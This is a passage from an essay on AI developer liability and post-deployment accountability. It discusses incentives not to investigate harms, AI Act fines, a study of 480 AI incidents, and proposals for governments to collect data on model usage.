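If the developer does not investigate, the victims have to do without its evidence. If they recover a tenth of their losses, the expected cost is

0.2 × 0.1 × €80 million = €1.6 million

Ignorance saves the developer €5.4 million, although the investigation would have prevented €10 million of expected harm.

Strict liability, under which victims need not prove carelessness, would not solve the problem, because evidence that the model caused the harm would become even more damaging to the developer. Developers can also benefit from choosing a riskier kind of release, because harm is then harder to trace to them. After a cyberattack, a hosted model's logs may show that the attacker used it, but victims may never learn which open-weight model an attacker ran.

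One reply is to hold developers liable for dangers they should have known about, as both section 10 of the Restatement and the model bill do. Victims then don't have to prove that the developer knew of the danger, so more of them should win. In the example, however, investigating becomes cheaper for the developer only if victims can recover about 44% of their losses without the developer's evidence. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could increase damages when a developer failed to investigate or to employ independent evaluators. If victims could still prove only a tenth of their losses, investigating would become cheaper only if the developer had to pay more than four times the proven amount.

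Mandatory reporting is another reply, but it can make the problem worse if the deadline starts only when the developer learns of an incident. Carmakers have less room to avoid learning, because they must report counts of claims whether or not they think there is a defect. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are better designed in this respect than the American state laws, because a provider must actively collect data and correct the system as soon as it has reason to suspect a breach. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, a 2% chance of the maximum fine has an expected cost of €6 million, which is enough to outweigh the saving in the example, while a California fine of $1 million would not be enough.

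Liability also deters less when the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets. A company worth less than $1 trillion goes bankrupt whether it causes $1 trillion of damage or $5 trillion, so strict liability gives it no financial reason to choose the less destructive risk.

In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. The later article concludes that developers need a legal duty to investigate before harm occurs, and that independent people need the power to check the developers' work. This seems right for faults whose victims cannot easily prove their case. But it does not justify abolishing lawsuits, because without them developers would pay no compensation, whether they investigated or not.

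### A study of 480 incidents

How companies behave without such duties is hard to measure. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, May 2026) compared incidents from a public database with nine rules on what should happen after release, drawn from the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework. From 1,365 records, the study kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, after excluding scams, deliberate misuse and other cases that had little to do with the rules. Software then searched the reports for keywords that suggested monitoring, notification, correction or withdrawal.

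In 77.1% of the incidents, there was no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes. Among those serious enough for Article 73, 82.9% showed no evidence of a formal report. But in 57.5% of all incidents, somebody recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after harm had occurred and outsiders had complained.

These figures do not show that companies broke the law. The incidents happened before the AI Act's high-risk rules had any practical effect, and a keyword search of news stories misses any monitoring that journalists did not mention.

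The study's most striking comparison is also its least reliable. Mumtaz and colleagues rated 87.5% of the incidents that a company's own monitoring had detected as at least partly compliant with the AI Act, compared with 5.3% of the others. But their test for monitoring depended partly on how an incident was discovered, so incidents that monitoring had detected were almost bound to score well. They warn that there were only 24 such incidents and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways.

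Outsiders detected the other 456 incidents, which is a more useful finding, although companies probably fix many faults before they reach a public database. Journalists, users and researchers evidently supply much of what the public knows about AI failures, and a regulator that relied only on developers' reports would lose that information.

### Sharing data on use

A regulator needs to know how widely people use a model and how it fails, but the developer often cannot provide this information. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should collect three kinds of information: which companies have built a model into their products, how people use those products, and reports of any resulting harm or near misses. Developers and cloud hosts can often see which companies have done so.

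With such data, a regulator that learned a model had recommended a dangerous dose could find out which pharmacies' apps used the model and write to those pharmacies directly. Officials could also require more testing of a model that many hospitals rely on. Stein and Dunlop point out that Britain's statistics office already receives anonymised payment data from credit card companies, so there is a precedent for regularly sharing commercial data with a government. They also note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it comes with standard corrective actions. The American state laws are weak in this respect because they require reports but no corrective action.

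The data would be least complete for downloaded copies of open-weight models, which have no host to report them. Stein and Dunlop also acknowledge that scanning people's conversations with chatbots would give governments a new way to restrict political freedom. One option they mention is to limit usage monitoring to businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. This would protect most private conversations but leave out companion chatbots like the one in *Garcia*. For those, a regulator could ask for counts instead of conversations, such as how often the company's software detected talk of suicide and how often the chatbot then directed the user to help.
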